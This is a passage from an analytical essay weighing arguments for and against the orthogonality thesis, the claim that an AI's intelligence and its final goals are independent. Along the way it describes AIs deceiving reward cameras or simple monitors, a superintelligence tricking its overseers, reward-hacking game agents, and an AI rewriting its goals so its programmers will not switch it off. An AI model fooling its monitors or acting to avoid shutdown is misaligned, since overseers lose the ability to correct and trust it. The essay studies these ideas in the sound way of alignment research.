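No computer can run AIXI, and even AIXI-tl, the limited version, has more than 10³⁰ programs to consider if its length limit is 100 bits. When complexity is measured by description length, these designs are the best possible case for the strong form, because the code for the strategy machinery stays the same when the goal changes. But they show almost nothing about how much computation an efficient agent would need.

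Another limit, which Yudkowsky concedes, is that AIXI-tl can care only about its own inputs. Suppose a camera counts paperclips and sends AIXI-tl a reward for each one. The agent's goal is then the reward signal, so it could do just as well by holding a picture of paperclips in front of the camera. The slot in this design therefore accepts fewer goals than it appears to. The textbook agent avoids this problem if *U* refers to the part of its world model that represents paperclips themselves, but this assumes that the model already has such a part.

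Neither design deals with agents that rewrite themselves. Yudkowsky cites work on "tiling agents", which can approve successors that share their goals, much as a tile repeats a pattern. By early 2017, the most advanced of these agents could reason about themselves and keep their goals, and their designers could still give them any utility function. Their computing time grew roughly doubly exponentially with the size of the statements they considered. One doubly exponential function, 2 to the power 2ⁿ, reaches about 10³⁰⁸ when *n* is 10.

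Yudkowsky argues that a critic must explain why researchers could make such a design efficient for protecting sentient life but not for making paperclips. This is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks all AIs will end up benevolent. It does not settle whether efficient designs will keep the free slot for goals, and Christiano doubts that the argument from unlimited agents applies to efficiency at all.

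### Armstrong's three steps

Armstrong's paper discusses ideal agents first, then human-level AIs, then superintelligence. In an early draft, Armstrong wrote that he wanted to challenge people who assume that a sufficiently intelligent AI would work out the right morality, and that the paper would succeed if they had to give positive arguments for their view.

Armstrong's examples of ideal agents are AIXI and an agent advised by an imaginary supercomputer outside the universe that predicts the results of any action. He then imagines that such an agent, with some goal G, has to design an AI that could run in the real world and pursue G. If it succeeds, an efficient agent with goal G can exist, even though its designer cannot. A critic who denies this must hold that no efficient real-world algorithm could have goal G. It would follow that no training or evolution could produce one, and that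 a human society with a million years and vast resources could not design one. A wealthy society determined to achieve G would also fail, which Armstrong thinks contradicts everything people know about human nature.

For AIs at the human level, he starts from the range of goals that people already have, including those of saints, serial killers and conceptual artists. He assumes that if engineers can build such AIs at all, they can copy any goal that some human has had. To extend the range, he points out that a person with a gun to their head will work hard at almost anything. A programmer could build a similar threat into a single system by combining a simple monitor that measures progress towards a goal G with a capable AI that wants to avoid deletion. The system as a whole would then pursue G. He also suggests adding random changes to an AI's code, merging AIs with different goals, and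 building an "anti-agent" whose only aim is to frustrate someone else.

The gun example has the same weakness as the camera example, because a capable AI might find it easier to fool a simple monitor than to achieve G. Armstrong expects that an AI with a human-like mind would soon adopt the imposed goal as its own, as some hostages come to side with their captors, but this would depend on the design.

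For superintelligence, Armstrong separates two claims that would contradict the thesis. "Convergence" is the claim that every superintelligence humans could design would end up with one of a small set of goals. "Incompleteness" is the more modest claim that large categories of goals are out of reach. If convergence were true, designers who wanted a superintelligence with some other goal would always fail, even if they knew about the problem and did everything they could. Armstrong finds this very unlikely. He accepts that his argument is weaker against incompleteness, which would also refute the thesis if it were true.

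His best argument at this stage concerns an "oracle", a superintelligence that accurately answers questions about the world. If someone could build an oracle, they could connect it to a human-level AI with goal G. This AI would ask the oracle what various actions would lead to and choose the one that best served G. The combination would be a superintelligence with goal G. Any superintelligence must be able to predict the results of its actions anyway, so a critic has to explain why nobody could make that ability available for other purposes.

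Armstrong concludes that anyone who denies the thesis must accept all of the following:

- There are goals G such that an agent with goal G can build a superintelligence, and a superintelligence with goal G can exist, but the agent cannot build one that shares its goal.
- Goal G cannot arise by accident, and errors in building AIs do not greatly widen the range of goals.
- Nobody can build an oracle or a general-purpose planner, or redirect a superintelligence's planning abilities.
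- A superintelligence can always trick its overseers, however careful they are.
- People can write an algorithm that does certain things if it will keep running afterwards, but not one that does the same things if they will then switch it off.
- An AI will always come to care about things in the real world for their own sake.
- No trick that anyone could think of would constrain a superintelligence's goals.

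The item about switching off comes from a scheme in which people promise a benevolent AI some great good in return for a day's work towards G, then turn it off at the end of the day and start a fresh copy. The item about the real world rules out an AI that cares only about a computer game and trades useful advice for favours inside it.

The list is hard to defend for someone who believes in convergence, but other critics can reject most of it. Someone might think that a paperclip maximiser is possible but needs twice as much computation as an equally capable benevolent agent, and still agree that people can build oracles and control superintelligences. The list therefore supports the weak form more than the strong one. The oracle argument gives the strong form more support, because it describes strategy machinery that works for many goals. Even so, unless the oracle can also suggest plans,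 the combined system can only be as good as the plans it submits to the oracle.

Armstrong was less confident in the published paper than in the draft. In the draft, he proposed treating the thesis as established for theoretical agents until someone produced a convincing counterexample. In the published paper, he dropped that sentence and stated that his results do not "prove" the thesis for agents that people could build.

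### Minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5

Yudkowsky himself raises the objection that if the space of possible minds is so large that it must contain intelligent paperclip maximisers, it should also contain intelligent minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5. He goes through his arguments to see which of them would also prove that the second kind of mind exists.

He concedes that the argument from the size of the space of possible minds would apply equally to false beliefs about arithmetic. A sceptic can accept that minds with such beliefs exist somewhere and still expect them to be weak, unusually complicated or limited in how intelligent they could become. For someone who already finds paperclip maximisers bizarre, the argument establishes only an "ultraweak" form of the thesis, on which such minds exist but may be badly impaired. One Humean argument has the same problem. Every preference has a cause, and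 a different cause would produce a different preference, but the same is true of beliefs about arithmetic.

The other arguments do better, because false arithmetic damages an agent's predictions and an unusual preference need not. An agent that prefers paperclips to happiness can still order the right amount of wire, but an agent that believes 2 + 2 = 5 will order the wrong amount, whatever it wants the wire for. Also, no one knows of a simple and otherwise effective design that lets its programmer choose what 2 + 2 equals.

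Beliefs and goals are most alike in their reflective stability. An agent that believes the sky is green would not want to make itself believe that it is blue, since it would expect the new belief to be false. If this were the only consideration, every belief would be as stable as Gandhi's values. But a good reasoner that thinks the sky is probably green also has a reason to look up, and to change its mind if the sky is blue. A paperclip maximiser has no similar reason to let an observation decide whether it keeps wanting paperclips, because it would not expect doing so to produce more of them.

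This reply succeeds as long as having the wrong goal does not cause factual mistakes. Some moral internalists would reject that assumption because they think anyone who really understands what is right must be motivated by it.

### True but useless, or useful but implausible

Geraschenko (2016), in *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, argued that people defend the thesis in a form that is true but useless and then rely on a form that is useful but implausible, perhaps without noticing the switch. The earlier complaint that the thesis is true by definition if "goal" means whatever a powerful agent can want was half of this objection.

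Geraschenko's main example is an agent with circular preferences, which prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Such an agent would pay a little to swap B for A, then A for C, then C for B, and would end up with B again and less money. The defenders of the thesis he had talked to agreed that no arbitrarily powerful agent could have these preferences, and excluded them from the range of possible goals. He thought that a better understanding of intelligence would probably exclude many more goals. There might be theorems showing that great intelligence restricts an agent's goals, however large the space of minds is. There are infinitely many whole numbers, for example, but none of them has two different prime factorisations.

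Yudkowsky replied that the arguments get progressively stronger. The size of the space might seem to support circular preferences, but the later arguments about Gandhi and tiling agents do not. He added that everything he wants to infer from the thesis still follows if it covers only agents without circular preferences, since both a friendly AI and a paperclip maximiser would still be possible.

Geraschenko replied that the Gandhi argument shows that agents will try to preserve their preferences, but not that they can become arbitrarily powerful while doing so. He also thought the argument from agents with unlimited computing power covered a much wider range of minds than the ones people should care about.

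The strong form of the thesis is not useless, because it would be false if paperclip maximisers turned out to need extra machinery or computation. The critic's other points are harder to answer. The designs that allow the freest choice of goal need impossible amounts of computing power, and the arguments about practical agents depend on how those agents work. Yudkowsky's reply solves the problem of circular preferences for the paperclip maximiser, but it cannot rule out an undiscovered theorem that raises a different problem.

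### From possible to likely

Some critics accuse Bostrom in particular of the slide from possibility to probability described earlier. *Deconstructing Bostrom's classic argument for AI doom* presents a video discussion of Bostrom's case with the philosopher Lance Bush. The other participant has said that, on the most straightforward reading, two chapters of *Superintelligence* contain a "possibility-therefore-probability fallacy".

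Armstrong's fallback claim, that high intelligence "provides extremely little constraint" on an agent's final goals, also makes it easy to confuse what is possible with what is likely. He means that few combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible, but a reader could easily take him to mean that intelligent agents are about equally likely to have any goal. The argument from the space of minds invites a similar mistake. Even if most possible minds would be dangerous, it doesn't follow that an AI is likely to be, because developers don't pick minds even roughly at random.

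Defenders reply that they do not use the thesis in this way. Yudkowsky writes that it has no bearing on whether a researcher would want to build a paperclip maximiser. He uses it to argue that people could build a benevolent AI, and that if they tried and failed, the AI would not automatically become benevolent. Armstrong thinks it serves AI designers mainly as a warning that intelligence alone does not guarantee good goals.

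*Superintelligence* also suggests that the first superintelligence might have a random or very simple goal unless its makers take special care. This depends on Bostrom's separate claim that simple goals are easier to build in than human values, which could be false even if the thesis is true. By contrast, Yudkowsky and Soares, who also defend the thesis, think the only preferences that current training methods make especially easy to instil are complex, strange and unintended ones.

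## The case that sufficiently capable minds would not hold just any goal

Defenders of the orthogonality thesis assume that a mind could understand everything people understand and still want only paperclips. Many people find this hard to believe. Myers and Everett suggest in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* that people tacitly expect a more capable AI system to be more moral. Some philosophers have defended versions of that expectation. Others think intelligence restricts goals in ways unrelated to morality.

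An amoral superintelligence needs extra machinery to keep moral insight from affecting its decisions if such insight motivates every mind that has it. If the insight motivates only minds with some link between moral conclusions and action, the amoral agent lacks that link, and its program may be shorter than a moral agent's.

### Whether moral knowledge motivates every mind

According to *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021), Immanuel Kant held that more rational agents both understand better what is moral and are more motivated to act on it. A rationalist can defend this by comparing action with belief. Someone who accepts that the evidence conclusively shows it is raining, but does not believe it is raining, has reasoned badly. The rationalist thinks that someone who accepts that there is a conclusive reason not to kill, but feels no inclination to refrain,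 has made the same kind of mistake. If moral reasons apply to everyone regardless of what they want, a perfect reasoner would recognise and respond to them. A paperclip maximiser would therefore have a defect in its reasoning, which might well affect its other work.

Arbital uses the name "universalist moral internalism" for the claim that what is right must motivate anyone who understands it. This claim contradicts the orthogonality thesis. Philosophers usually use "moral internalism" for the weaker claim that when people call an act right, part of what they mean is that they are motivated to do it. This weaker claim is about people who make moral judgements and does not imply that every intelligent being would make them.

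Leonard Dung argues in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) that even a strong version of ordinary internalism is compatible with orthogonality. He considers an argument that the mathematician Olle Häggström set out in 2018. Suppose there are objective moral truths (moral realism), people can know them, and anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it. A superintelligence would know the moral truths, so it would apparently be motivated to act on them.

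These premises are reasonably popular. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are especially likely to reject internalism, so the real figure is probably lower.

Many internalists also claim only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational. A superintelligence might not be psychologically normal. The rationality condition helps defenders of orthogonality less, because a rationalist would insist that a superintelligence is practically rational.

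Dung's main reply, which does not depend on these conditions, is that strong internalism does not rule out a superintelligence that says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. He compares it to an amoralist, such as a professor of moral philosophy who gives excellent ethical advice but has no inclination to follow it. Strong internalists usually accept that such a person could exist and deny only that the professor sincerely judges anything to be wrong. On one account, the professor uses "wrong" as if in inverted commas, without really meaning it. Strong internalism likewise implies that the machine has not made a genuine moral judgement, a conclusion Dung calls "not comforting."

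Ordinary internalism therefore does not require the machine to have a part that blocks its moral conclusions from motivating it. The machine has no link between those conclusions and its motives, so internalists do not call the conclusions moral judgements.

A rationalist who says that the machine does not "truly" understand rightness must also show that this lack would make it worse at something else. Arbital describes a paperclip maximiser that predicts with extreme accuracy what people will say and think about right and wrong, and makes no other factual mistakes. If it still lacks some kind of moral understanding, that does not make it less competent. It might even know that humane values are better justified than its own. When it rewrites its code, it judges the new code by how many paperclips it would produce, not by whether it is justified. Its behaviour is therefore no evidence for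 moral relativism.

### Whether learning requires moral goals

Intelligence and morality may also be connected through learning. Dung discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's hypothesis that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features may depend on each other. As evidence, Railton points to the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If he is right, designers could not easily remove an advanced AI's responsiveness to ethics without seriously damaging its general problem-solving. He claims only that moral abilities might develop by default, not that every possible superintelligence would be moral.

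In a plain-language summary of his paper, Dung mentions computer scientist Scott Aaronson's related observation that very few great twentieth-century scientists and intellectuals supported Nazi Germany. This is weak evidence about AI. Those people all had human brains and upbringings, so their intelligence may have improved their reasoning about values they already had.

Dung replies, much as Yudkowsky and Soares do, that a superintelligence could excel at moral reasoning and not care about the conclusions. The orthogonality thesis separates intelligence only from final goals. The reply is good if being "responsive" to ethical features means being able to recognise them, but less convincing if a mind has to care about other people to learn to understand them. Dung accepts that a critic could refute the thesis by showing that some abilities require particular final goals, but he thinks the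 usual moral arguments do not attempt this.

People sometimes change their final goals after reflection, and a critic can ask why a superintelligence would be different. Dung answers that a human's final goals may really be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people do not revise. This makes human goals look more fixed, but only by excluding the moral and religious commitments that people do rethink. He also answers that AI systems may differ from humans in this respect.

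To support that answer, Dung describes how developers train AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to score well on a reward function they choose. They can train a very sophisticated model to maximise something as trivial as a video game score. Some systems have learned to circle endlessly for points instead of playing the game as intended. Dung concludes that skill at earning reward is largely independent of what the reward is for. His argument assumes that the reward function determines the system's goal, and he supports this assumption with an account of goals as patterns of behaviour. He leaves open whether developers could use just any reward function to teach the broad real-world competence of a superintelligence. This matters because an agent might become good at one game with almost any reward, yet need a much narrower range of rewards to become good at everything.

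In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) examined three ways intelligence might lead an AI to treat people well: the AI might find kindness useful, develop a lasting benevolent disposition, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They judged each either insufficient or unlikely unless designers deliberately arranged for it.

### Whether intelligence includes judging ends

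Müller and Cannon argue that the standard case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two different senses. They reduce the case to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. They think both are true when charitably interpreted. The first premise concerns general intelligence, because people expect to lose control to a mind like a human's but better in nearly every area. The orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal. If "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion does not follow.

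Müller and Cannon then try reading both premises as claims about general intelligence, which makes orthogonality doubtful. People can reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the new ones. A person brought up to care only about counting grains of sand could reconsider and give up that goal, so a mind far superior to a human's should be able to as well.

If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the loss of control becomes doubtful. Programs such as AlphaGo play Go better than any human but threaten nobody, because they consider only the game. A dangerous version would have to consider its wider situation and realise, for example, that it could not win if someone switched it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent to lose.

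Müller and Cannon compare this ability to an army general's. A general keeps reassessing what the problem is, while a foot soldier finds good ways to follow orders. They ask why an AI that could think like a general would never conclude that some things are more important than winning at Go. It seems arbitrary to suppose that the AI could work out that killing everyone would improve its chances, but not that it should keep its promises. On their view, a superintelligence with a fixed, trivial goal would seem to need something that stopped it from seriously reconsidering its ends but left it free to think about any means.

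Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that nothing need stop a superintelligence from considering any claim that people can, but whether it accepted the claim would depend on whether the claim was true. Greater intelligence should make an agent less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", keeping a promise is no better than breaking it when the number of wins is the same. The AI might agree that sparing people would be better in the sense of "causes less suffering", but it could still kill them because it cares about Go and not about suffering.

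Häggström also expects that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal and sometimes would. But it would judge any replacement by its present goal, as Gandhi does with the murder pill, so a paperclip maximiser would rarely switch to the goal of preserving ecosystems.

This is a good answer to the charge that the line is arbitrary. The AI looks beyond the board because doing so helps it win, whereas asking whether winning is worthwhile usually does not. The comparison with the general supports Häggström, because a general who decides to lose a battle does so to win the war, so she too is judging means.

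The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligent paperclip maximiser could not realise that ecosystems matter more than paperclips and change its goal. Häggström answered that an AI that did this would never have been a true paperclip maximiser. Its real goal would have been something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal, then pursue that". He later admitted that this answer is partly circular, because it assumes that a stable goal of making paperclips is possible. The answer would fail if there were an objective morality that any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn and would then have to obey. Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical of it. Even if such a morality existed, it might not protect people. If it required as much pleasure as possible, a superintelligence that obeyed it might replace human brains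 with matter that could feel more pleasure.

In his exchange with Lindenfors, Häggström argues that an agent able to reason its way out of making paperclips needs machinery that a plain paperclip maximiser does not, namely an instruction to look for worthier goals and a measure of worth.

Häggström and Dung both expect a rational agent to protect its goals, but *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* denies that rationality requires this. If that paper is right, a superintelligence could abandon the goal of making paperclips without making any mistake. But it would not have to adopt moral goals instead. One commenter who defends the paper grants that a pure egoist might want to remain an egoist even if moral realism is true.

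One can also define "intelligence" to include having reasonable ends. The orthogonality thesis would then be false by definition, but machines would be no less powerful. Arbital gives the example of an agent that can build Dyson spheres, vast structures that capture a star's energy, and could still build them if philosophers declined to call it intelligent. Müller and Cannon make a more substantial claim, that the ability to look beyond a narrow task brings the ability to question goals. They also accept that an AI with only instrumental intelligence could do very significant damage.

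Some critics of arguments for AI risk do not dispute the orthogonality thesis. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (2024), Sharadin supposes that intelligence places no limits on goals and questions whether frightening conclusions follow.

### Land and the Diagonality Thesis

Intelligence might restrict goals without forcing every agent to share the same one. Häggström, drawing on a suggestion from Armstrong, pictures an agent's goal as a point that moves through the space of possible goals as the agent revises it. The point could come to rest almost anywhere according to the orthogonality thesis, and in only one place according to the Tall Order, but the number of possible resting places could also be somewhere in between.

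Perhaps only some goals can remain stable in powerful, practical agents, for example because trainers can check only goals about an agent's own sense data, and human-friendly goals might not be among the stable ones. Arbital reports that Christiano takes this possibility seriously, though he does not think it is the most likely one. In the comments, Christiano wrote that if orthogonality fails, it is much more likely to fail for human values than for paperclips.

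The philosopher Nick Land thinks sufficiently capable minds would settle on only one goal, intelligence itself. He starts from what he calls "Omohundro drives", after the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. These include self-preservation, efficiency, acquiring resources and creativity. Defenders of orthogonality agree that almost any agent would want these as means. Land goes much further in a blog post that Pollack quotes in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, claiming that "Omohundro drives exhaust the domain of real purposes". He argues that nature has only ever produced terminal values by exaggerating instrumental ones.

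Land may be right about where human values came from. Loyalty and love probably spread because they helped people's ancestors survive and raise children, and people now value them for their own sake. But if means often turn into ends, agents with different histories should have different ends, and humans have acquired many besides intelligence. Pollack adds that if nature contains no higher purpose, he is free to choose whatever goals he likes, which is much closer to orthogonality than to Land's conclusion.

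In *Book Review: Xenosystems*, Jessica Taylor thinks Land's best argument is probably in the essay "Will-to-Think". Land changes the Gandhi example so that the pill greatly increases Gandhi's intelligence but might also change his values in ways he cannot predict. Only someone who had already taken the pill could follow the reasoning behind the changes. Land argues that people have no better guide than intelligence to what they should do, because anyone who tries to reason about refusing the pill is already relying on thought. He also expects agents who refuse to think further to lose to those who continue.

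A commenter on Taylor's review objects that Gandhi could look for a safer way to become more intelligent, or first work out what it would mean to preserve his values. Taylor replies that thinking about these questions would in practice change Gandhi's values too. The commenter points out that some people think about metaethics, decide that there are no objective moral truths, and keep the values they had. Land's example is also more persuasive when the agent is unsure what it ultimately wants. A paperclip maximiser with a precise goal could refuse the pill unless the extra intelligence was worth the risk of losing that goal.

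Land does not state his view precisely, so Taylor formulates it as the Diagonality Thesis: final goals tend to converge to a point as intelligence increases. She rejects it because the standard theories of ideal rationality leave at least two things open. One is an agent's prior, the probabilities it assigns before it has any evidence. Evidence can bring agents with different priors into agreement, but not about claims that nobody can test. The other is the utility function. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions will act as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. The conditions rule out circular preferences, but they allow a utility function that counts paperclips, staples or mathematical discoveries. Two ideally rational agents could therefore have the same evidence and still want different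 things.

This is a strong objection to the idea that rationality alone makes goals converge, but it does not rule out convergence for other reasons, such as competition. Taylor doubts that competition among many agents would realistically produce an AI whose goal humans had fixed in advance, although she does not think Land has shown that a paperclip maximiser is impossible in theory.

Land also believes that an advanced intelligence must act on itself and examine its own values. If so, a paperclip maximiser would need an extra part to protect its goal from the scrutiny it applied to everything else. But if the original Gandhi argument is right, the maximiser could examine its goal and still choose to keep it, so it would not need that part.

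### Changing a goal to influence other agents

Sometimes an agent would make more paperclips by ceasing to be a pure paperclip maximiser. Bostrom had already noted that an agent might change its goals to win the trust of others who can inspect them. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, develop this into a counterexample. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence.)

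In their story, an AI that cares only about paperclips reaches human-level intelligence and realises that its programmers will probably switch it off. It considers promising to look after them, but it knows it would break the promise once it no longer feared them, and that they would expect this. It therefore rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' desires, because it expects to make more paperclips this way than if they switched it off. When it later becomes powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to.

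Such a change of goal usually makes sense only if the agent expects it to serve its present goal, cares how other agents treat it, and has a goal they can at least partly observe. The best goal to have can then be strange. Suppose two agents must agree on how to split $100, or else get nothing. An agent that visibly hates receiving less than $80 will probably get $80. If both agents make themselves like this, they won't agree, and neither will get anything.

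The pressure on agents to change their goals is greatest when many agents with the same technology compete for scarce resources and a slight disadvantage is fatal. Each agent can gain an edge by giving a little more weight to whatever helps it influence the others, such as traits that make it a more reliable ally. Unless the agents agree on a limit, those that survive may give up almost all their original goals and end up wanting nearly the same thing.

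Miller and colleagues say their examples refute only a strong thesis, that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any goal in any given environment. Yudkowsky's strong form is a different claim, about complexity and efficiency. The examples do not refute a weaker thesis, that each such combination is possible in some environment. An agent far more powerful than its neighbours does not need to win their trust, and Miller and colleagues accept that the full orthogonality thesis applies to it. Even in a crowded environment, the paperclip maximiser changes its goal because it wants paperclips, not because it discovers that they are worthless. An agent that wanted staples could change its goal for the same kind of reason.

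Changing goals in this way requires extra machinery. The agent has to make its goal easy for others to read and convince them that the change is real. It may also have to search its own code for a hidden program that its earlier self planted to restore the old goal.

An agent that rewrites its goal may also need protection against further changes. Suppose a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each adopts a goal that gives half its weight to paperclips and half to thumbtacks. A powerful third agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its goal. The allies agree, because under their mixed goal the extra thumbtacks are worth more than all the lost paperclips. The former paperclip maximiser now works to get rid of paperclips. To prevent this, it would have had to include a rule in its first rewrite against any later change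 that was bad for its original goal.

An agent whose original goal suited its neighbours could avoid some of this work, though it might still have to prove what its goal was. A paperclip maximiser among powerful neighbours could therefore need somewhat more machinery than an equally capable agent with a more welcome goal. The difference would come from how the neighbours react to paperclip maximisers, and it would disappear if the neighbours were too weak to matter.

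## The case that separation is possible but costs efficiency

A highly intelligent paperclip maximiser might be possible but at a disadvantage, because some goals might take more computation to pursue than others. Supporters of this view accept that a capable agent could have any tractable goal, but doubt that all such agents would be equally efficient. Their view does not depend on any claim about morality. If they are right, the weak form of the orthogonality thesis is true and the strong form is false.

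### Christiano's doubts

Paul Christiano made this case to Yudkowsky in the comments on Arbital. Yudkowsky was content with 95% efficiency, while Christiano wanted the efficiency gap to shrink to nothing. Yudkowsky was 99% confident in the thesis. Christiano thought this was much too confident even if the thesis required only 50% efficiency, although he would then call it "very likely". His doubt came more from how little anyone understands such agents than from any particular way the thesis could fail.

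Christiano's most detailed suggestion concerns how a goal reaches the many parts of a large agent. Such an agent makes decisions at every scale, from which planet to mine to how to shape a valve. The strong form seems to require that most of this work is generic, so that the same lower-level machinery can serve any top-level goal. Christiano suggests that this might not be possible, because any block of activity above a certain size may have to reflect the agent's goal, and nobody may be able to steer it towards a goal that played no part in shaping it.

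The agent would then have to devote a share of its storage and internal communication to the content of its goal, and the size of that share would limit how finely the goal could guide its behaviour. Christiano imagines a share of one part in a billion. Suppose a group of components exchanges a million bits while designing a valve. On average, only a thousandth of a bit would concern the goal, so the group would almost always design the same valve whatever the agent wanted. The goal could regularly affect only decisions that involved about a billion bits or more.

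This would hardly matter to a paperclip maximiser, which needs valves that work, but it could matter to an agent with more complicated values, such as one that cares whether the computations used to design the valves are sentient. That agent would have to send more information about its goal to more places, so it would do slightly more work.

The lower bound on a policy's complexity includes the goal only once, however many parts of the agent use it. Communicating information about the goal can take many more bits than storing it, because every part that needs the information has to receive it. If a million components each needed the same 1,000-bit summary of the goal, the agent would have to send a billion bits, although the summary would add only 1,000 bits to its description length.

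An agent might be able to state a complicated goal briefly by pointing to it, as in Bostrom's example of the envelope. Christiano replies that even a short pointer could be longer than the simplest goals, so some difference in efficiency would remain. The agent's components would also still need whatever information the envelope contained about their own decisions.

Whether this overhead matters for very large agents depends on how often their parts have to consult the goal. If the agent consults it only for a few big decisions, the overhead stays about the same as the agent grows, so its share of the agent's resources shrinks towards zero, which would satisfy even Christiano's standard. But if each new part regularly needs information about the goal, the overhead grows in proportion to the agent and its share never shrinks. Yudkowsky's argument that nobody has to think about paperclips while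 laying rails suggests that a paperclip maximiser's overhead would stay about the same. A ban on sentient computations could apply to every part of the agent, so the overhead of following it might well grow with the agent.

### Parts that spread for their own sake

Christiano also worries about competition inside an agent. A powerful mind might contain many different processes, some of which are good at getting the agent to run them more often and give them more resources, whether or not they serve its goal. The agent would need to keep suppressing these processes, much as a body suppresses cancers.

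Every competent agent may need to do some of this, in which case the work would not give any particular goal an advantage. But an agent that wanted only to reproduce and expand its influence might need to do less of it. It could let its internal character change under competitive pressure, because any character that spread would be close enough to what it wanted. An agent with a fixed external goal could not let its character change so freely.

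A related possibility is that the most useful algorithms, like AIXI-tl, optimise only their own inputs. An agent using them might then have to spend a constant fraction of its resources directing them towards things in the outside world. Christiano thinks this may just be another description of the same problem.

Arbital's entry on instrumental goals offers a partial reply. The best chess programs look for the move that gives the best chance of winning, given the moves likely to follow. Nobody has found it more efficient to fill a program with competing agents, one that always protects the queen and another that always tries to control the centre. This shows that strong play does not require such competition. However, a chess program is small and its designers choose its parts, whereas Christiano is talking about huge systems whose parts may change in ways nobody planned.

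### What a 5% handicap costs

Yudkowsky argued that an agent with human values and 95% efficiency would not be at a disadvantage in colonising other galaxies, or in taking over the world while AI capabilities were growing very rapidly. Christiano agreed that such a handicap would be "regrettable but certainly not catastrophic", and used a toy model to estimate its effect.

In the model, two projects compete and the more productive one takes over the world. Each project's productivity varies at random, following a log-normal distribution with a standard deviation of a factor of two. If one project is 5% less productive on average, its chance of winning falls only from 50% to about 48%, because the handicap is small compared with the random variation.

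The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If productivity typically varied by only 10%, the same handicap would reduce the chance of winning to about 35%. Christiano notes that the handicap also matters more if the race lasts long enough for luck to average out. If the project with the better average over 100 independent periods won, the weaker one would win about 30% of the time. The handicap also matters more with more competitors. In a race between ten equal projects, a 5% handicap reduces one project's chance of winning from 10% to about 9%, a bigger proportional loss than in a race between two.

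After allowing for his other views, Christiano guessed that the overall loss might be tenths of a percent, and that even a little international coordination could avoid it. But in the model, the handicap is a one-off reduction in productivity. A 5% reduction in the growth rate would be more serious. The slower agent would double its resources 19 times while its rival doubled them 20 times, and would end up with half as much. After 200 doublings by the rival, the slower agent would have about a thousandth as much.

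Christiano was more concerned about how people estimate these losses. He thinks it is easy to argue carelessly that one approach to AI is 10% as effective as another when the true figure is 0.0001%. He therefore prefers to aim for a gap that disappears, unless that turns out to be impossible.

### Factored agents and learned shortcuts

Beren Millidge, a machine-learning researcher, makes a different argument about lost efficiency in *orthogonality is expensive*. He begins with a fully factored agent, whose world model, planner and goal are separate parts, so an engineer can replace any one without changing the others.

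A warehouse robot that works in this way might have the goal of collecting red boxes. If it has ten possible actions at each step and looks six steps ahead, it has to compare up to a million sequences of actions. It can reduce that number by ignoring unpromising sequences, but it still has to plan again whenever its situation changes. If its owner wants blue boxes instead, the robot needs only a new goal.

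Another robot could learn a policy directly from reward. During training, it tries many actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that led to red boxes. It can then choose each action with a single pass through a neural network. This is an amortised policy, like that of the large chess network. But what the network has learned about collecting red boxes may be useless for collecting blue ones. It may not even have learned to recognise blue boxes, since they never affected its reward.

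Many practical systems combine the two approaches. AlphaGo uses neural networks to suggest moves and estimate who is winning, and then searches ahead from the most promising moves. The search is fairly general, but the networks were trained for winning at Go. If the goal were different, even on the same board, they would often direct the search toward the wrong moves.

Planning and learning can also partly replace each other. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) trained AlphaZero, a later program of the same type, to play the board game Hex, and found a simple relationship between the computing power needed in training and during play. A search during play only has to solve the current position, while training has to prepare the program for all the positions it might meet. Learned shortcuts are therefore most worthwhile for an agent that will face many similar situations with the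 same goal.

Millidge concludes that full separation is inefficient. The agent has to learn and remember facts that are irrelevant to its present goal, in case they matter for another. It also has to give up algorithms designed for one kind of problem and shortcuts for patterns that recur in one task. He still considers separation possible. Engineers can choose how much flexibility to give a system, and he thinks the important question is how much efficiency a highly capable system loses with each increase in flexibility.

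### Why a specialised world model can be simpler

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, support part of Millidge's argument with mathematics. Many planners use a value function, which estimates how much future reward an agent can expect from each state of the world. To update the value *v* of a state *s* under a policy π, the planner calculates

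expected value of [*r*(*s*, *a*) + γ*v*(*s*′)]

where *a* is the action that π selects, *r* is the immediate reward, *s*′ is the next state, and γ is a number below 1 that gives less weight to later rewards. Two world models are "value equivalent" for a set of policies and value functions if they always give the same answers to this calculation. The planner can then use whichever is simpler, even if it makes false predictions about everything else.

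Suppose the world has 100 states and the agent has five actions. For each of the 500 combinations of state and action, a complete model must give the probabilities of reaching all 100 states. Each set of probabilities adds up to 1, so the model needs 99 independent numbers per combination, or 49,500 in total. If the model has to give correct answers for all five actions but only ten unrelated value functions, the bound that Grimm and colleagues prove allows up to 45,000 of these numbers to vary. This freedom shrinks as the agent needs more value functions, and with 100 unrelated ones, only the perfect model works.

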